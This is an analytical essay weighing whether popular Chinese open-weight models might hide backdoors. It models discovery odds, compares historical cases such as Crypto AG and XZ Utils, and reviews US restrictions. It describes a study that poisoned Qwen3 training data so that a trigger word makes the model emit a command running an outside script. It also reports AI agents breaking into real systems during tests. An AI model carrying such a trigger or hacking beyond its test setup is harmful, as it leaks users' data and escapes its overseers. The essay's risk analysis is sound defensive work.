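The result depends most on p, the starting probability. A starting probability of 1 percent falls to 0.9 percent for the targeted backdoor and 0.5 percent for the crude one, while 20 percent falls to 19 and 10 percent. Two people who disagree about whether Alibaba or DeepSeek would plant a backdoor will therefore still disagree after years without public evidence of one, even if they accept the same value of D.

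In the targeted example, firing limits D more than the other three steps do. If the trigger were certain to occur where people keep records, D would rise from 0.06 to 0.2, but the final probability would fall only to 4.0 percent. Lowering the probability from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would require a D of about 0.9. If all four steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of more than 97 percent to reach that value.

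A buyer usually doesn't know which kind of backdoor to worry about. Suppose the 5 percent probability is split evenly between the two kinds. If no one has publicly reported misbehaviour, the total falls to about 3.6 percent, and targeted backdoors account for two thirds of it. The public would probably have noticed crude misbehaviour already, so a buyer with a limited budget should spend it on testing for triggers specific to its own work.

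D also depends on how long the model has been available. If a backdoor had a 2 percent chance of becoming public each month, D would be about 6 percent after three months and 52 percent after three years. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out in late August 2026, so a lack of public reports by December is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor. Developers now replace their models so often that many users will have moved to a new one before a lack of reports about the old one is strong evidence.

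### How long earlier backdoors stayed secret

Older cases of tampering with security products and ordinary software give some idea of how large the four probabilities might be.

| Case | Time in secret | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG cipher machines | About 50 years, from 1970 to 2020 | Journalists obtained internal intelligence histories |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator that NIST approved | 7 years, from 2006 to 2013 | Researchers found the weakness within about a year, and leaked documents later gave evidence of intent |
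| SolarWinds Orion | About 9 months in 2020 | A security company investigated a break-in at its own offices |
| XZ Utils | About 5 weeks in 2024 | An engineer investigated slow logins |

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and had it rig many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Iran became suspicious and arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that American intelligence had rigged the machines, but many governments kept buying them. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story in February 2020. Over half a century, the 0.8 probability of disclosure in the targeted example would have been far too high for a secret kept by a few officials who all wanted to protect it.

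Dual_EC_DRBG was hard to recognise as a backdoor because the researchers who found the weakness couldn't tell whether anyone was able to use it. The generator also allowed a second backdoor. Juniper Networks had used it in firewalls with a constant of its own choosing, and in 2012 an intruder replaced that constant. The security company took three years to notice this change to a few lines of its own product. In December 2015, it announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code.

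SolarWinds made Orion, a program that companies use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code into Orion updates from March 2020. Around 18,000 customers installed the updates, but the intruders exploited only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The code waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, and checked for security tools first. In May, the US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a server running Orion, but investigators didn't identify the cause. The security company FireEye found the malicious code in December, after an unfamiliar phone was registered to an employee's account.

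Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years preparing an attack on XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan gradually won the trust of the volunteer who maintained the program, then released a version with a backdoor in February 2024. The attack failed within weeks, after Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. Most major Linux systems had included the backdoored version only in test releases.

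People cite the XZ backdoor both as proof that backdoors in open software get caught and as proof that this one nearly wasn't. Both are fair, but the more important point for AI models is that once Freund became suspicious, he could read the code and trace the delay to the instructions that caused it. A person who notices a model doing something odd has no comparable code to read, which is why investigators of the Qwen upload attempt still can't say what caused it. Malicious behaviour is therefore probably less likely to be recognised in a model than in a program.

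An open-weight model, however, leaves unusually durable evidence, because researchers can keep testing downloaded copies for years with better methods, whereas the owner of a hosted model can delete the old version. Check Point could replay the Qwen incident within days because anyone could get the model. An attacker who plants a backdoor in published weights has to count on it evading both today's scanners and those of 2030.

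All four cases in the table eventually became public. Because the table can't include backdoors that are still secret, it makes discovery look quicker and more certain than it is.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems during tests. These cases show how long serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed even when a company has complete records of it. They can't show how often people recognise a backdoor, because nobody had planted the behaviour.

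OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Washington and Beijing were arguing that week about whose models other countries should use, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

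These were favourable conditions for discovery. The developer ran the tests, recorded what the models did and had a strong interest in knowing if they attacked anyone. The attacks used several steps and affected real organisations. Yet Anthropic found its first three only by searching old records after another company's models had caused a public incident. The behaviour had fired and been recorded, but nobody noticed it until they searched the records for it. The value of 0.9 for notice in the crude example may therefore be too high unless the victims or the public can also see what happened.

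The cases also suggest that one disclosure can lead to others. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Within about two months, four of the largest American developers had acknowledged the same kind of failure. If someone proved a backdoor in one major model, other developers and outside researchers would probably start looking for similar ones, and D would rise for every model. Few people are looking now, so the current lack of public evidence is weaker evidence than it would be after such a search.

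### Reasons to think a backdoor unlikely

The popularity of major open-weight models is only limited evidence that they have no backdoors, though some people cite it as one reason to think backdoors improbable whatever the tests show. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family at more than 700 million and the Chinese share of the world's AI workloads at 30 percent by the end of 2025, up from 1 percent a year earlier. With that many users, a backdoor that fired on common prompts would almost certainly fire for somebody, but that person may not notice, because most users don't record network traffic or examine code for flaws. If the trigger is a document that only one ministry has, other users won't set off the backdoor, however many of them there are. Wide use didn't protect the 18,000 customers who installed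 the compromised SolarWinds updates.

A company that wants to sell its models abroad would lose much of its foreign business if somebody proved that it had planted a backdoor, and published weights would preserve the proof. This risk to its reputation is a good reason to lower p for a backdoor ordered by the company's leadership. It is a much weaker reason to lower p for one planted by a rogue employee or by a stranger who posts poisoned web pages, because neither would lose that business. A government might also be willing to sacrifice a company's business for a sufficiently valuable secret, and Crypto AG's owners were able to benefit from its good reputation for decades because the secret was kept.

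Spies also have easier methods than hiding malicious behaviour in a model. A company that runs a hosted model already receives its customers' prompts, and stolen passwords or ordinary malware work against most targets. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, thinks safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. This is probably right for a typical business, but it is less reassuring for a defence ministry, which runs open-weight models on its own machines to defeat those easier methods. If the machines are offline, an attacker would still have to rely on something slower than an upload, such as flawed code written by the model.

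Together, these arguments justify a low p for most users. They do much less to raise D, so the lack of public cases won't persuade someone who finds the arguments unconvincing.

### A backdoor that leaves no public trace

Others reply that a skilled attacker would design the backdoor so that the public never saw it, and recent experiments support them on the technical point. 凤凰网科技 reported in November on a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text. The poisoned text looked ordinary and included material such as the notes programmers attach to code changes. From it, the models learned to respond to any file path containing the word "anthropic" by writing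 a command that runs a script from an outside server.

The researchers then trained the models to act as agents that operate a computer's command line, using only clean data for the three later stages of training. The backdoor survived in the largest agent, which produced the attacker's command for 92.7 percent of test prompts containing the trigger and 0.0 percent of ordinary requests. A company whose files never mentioned Anthropic could have used this agent for years and added nothing to D except a further absence of reports.

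The 92.7 percent figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command. If all the prompts were equally susceptible, this would correspond to a success rate of only about 8 percent per answer. That may suit an attacker who can wait, since an agent that handles the same files every day will provide many chances, and a command that appears once in twelve attempts is easier to mistake for a glitch. The models were also small, and 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training text is a very large amount to poison.

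The experiment shows that a backdoor could stay out of public view, but it gives no estimate of how many developers or intruders have planted one. A narrow trigger also limits what the attacker can gain. If it fires in only one organisation, the attacker gets only that organisation's secrets, and only if the organisation adopts the model and gives it access to something valuable. A wider trigger could expose more secrets but would be more likely to fire in front of a researcher. The backdoors most likely to stay secret are therefore limited to a few valuable targets, so a foreign ministry has much more reason to worry about them than a restaurant does.

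Some of the people who might discover such a backdoor wouldn't publish it. An intelligence agency that found one in a rival's model might watch it or feed it false information instead. A company that suffered a leak might settle the matter quietly, and assessors who work inside a developer publish under its redaction rules. Some governments may therefore know more than they say, though outsiders can't assume that they do.

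### Restrictions without proof

Some governments have acted without waiting for evidence. On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had. The public learned of the order only in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the order rests on a 2018 law about government supply-chain security and doesn't ban private use. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025.

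According to Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, DHS's main concern is that American officials' prompts could end up on DeepSeek's servers in China, where the government's cyber and intelligence services have broad legal authority to enter private companies' systems. DHS also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The evidence it cites publicly includes DeepSeek's privacy policy and a security company's analysis that found serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of this shows that the weights contain a backdoor.

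The order nevertheless covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models, including some that never contact a Chinese server. The case for removing those has to depend on what the model weights might do. Agencies can request an exception. While they remove the products, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic and add controls against data exfiltration. China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security".

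Two Republican House chairmen want to go further and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They made the recommendation in a joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November after a seven-month investigation. One of the report's five findings is that these models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

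The chairmen's main argument for acting early is an analogy with Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think that AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from. This is a sound reason to keep an inventory of the models in use, even if none of them has a backdoor, but it doesn't make a backdoor any more likely. The chairmen's report has a classified annex, so they may know of evidence that the public can't assess.

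It can be perfectly rational to restrict a model that probably has no backdoor. Suppose a successful leak would cost an organisation L, and switching to another model would cost C. If the suspect model has a probability p₁ of leaking the organisation's data through a backdoor and the replacement has a probability p₂, switching is worthwhile when

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

Suppose a ministry would lose $100 million from a leak and could switch for $2 million, and assume for simplicity that any backdoor would leak its data. If p₁ is 4.7 percent and p₂ is 1 percent, switching avoids an expected loss of $3.7 million, so the ministry should switch. If p₁ is instead 2.4 percent, switching avoids an expected loss of $1.4 million, so the ministry should stay. A restaurant that would lose $100,000 from a leak would avoid an expected loss of only $3,700 in the first case and $1,400 in the second, so it probably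 shouldn't spend much time on the decision.

Opponents of broad restrictions think C is larger than officials admit. According to Shopifreaks, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the July break-in because American frontier models had refused to handle the attack commands. A ban would have removed that option in an emergency. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who takes the security risks seriously, told Rest of World that developers can train out the censorship and that governments could require labels on products built with Chinese models. Labels would help buyers who want to avoid these models, but wouldn't show whether the models contain a backdoor.

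There is also some evidence that products derived from a Chinese model don't always inherit its faults. Albergotti describes an experiment in which CTGT, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, trained a new model on text written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 152 matched pairs of prompts, the DeepSeek model's political censorship did not carry over to the new model. CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't test for backdoors. A backdoor might be even less likely to carry over, since the text would contain examples of it only if the prompts used to produce the text included the trigger. But this applies only to new models trained on another model's output. A product that runs DeepSeek's own weights, or a retrained copy of them, could still have any backdoor in the original.

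### An argument that would condemn every model

Public silence is no reason to become more suspicious of a model, because a clean model is at least as likely to produce silence as a doctored one. Critics of the Chinese models sometimes respond to clean tests and public silence by saying that a good backdoor would produce exactly these results. They are partly right, because D is zero for a perfectly hidden backdoor, so silence doesn't change the probability that one exists.

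If D is zero for a skilled attacker's backdoor, it is zero for American, French and Canadian models too. A Chinese official could make the same argument against Claude or GPT, and Beijing's warnings about Claude Code already resemble it. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes warnings that the two governments issued in the same week of July. If no evidence could weaken the argument, every country would have to reject every model it hadn't trained itself. Even its own models might have been trained on poisoned web text or tampered with by a disloyal employee.

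A critic who treats one model differently from another has to justify it by giving reasons why p differs between them. Respectable reasons include that the developer may be subject to a government that can give it secret orders, that this government may have a strong interest in the buyer's secrets, and that the developer may refuse to show outsiders its training data. People can check and dispute each of these claims, and some could change. If outsiders found an innocent source for the Qwen upload in Alibaba's training environments, a critic who still refused to lower p for that model would be objecting to the developer's nationality and should say that openly.

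That can still be a legitimate reason for a government's decision. A defence ministry doesn't need to prove that a repairer is a spy before it bars a rival state's company from repairing its radios. But such a rule is a judgement about whom to depend on, and it should apply to the uses where dependence is dangerous. DHS and the House chairmen would have a stronger case if they defended their restrictions in those terms instead of suggesting that the weights may contain something nobody has publicly found.
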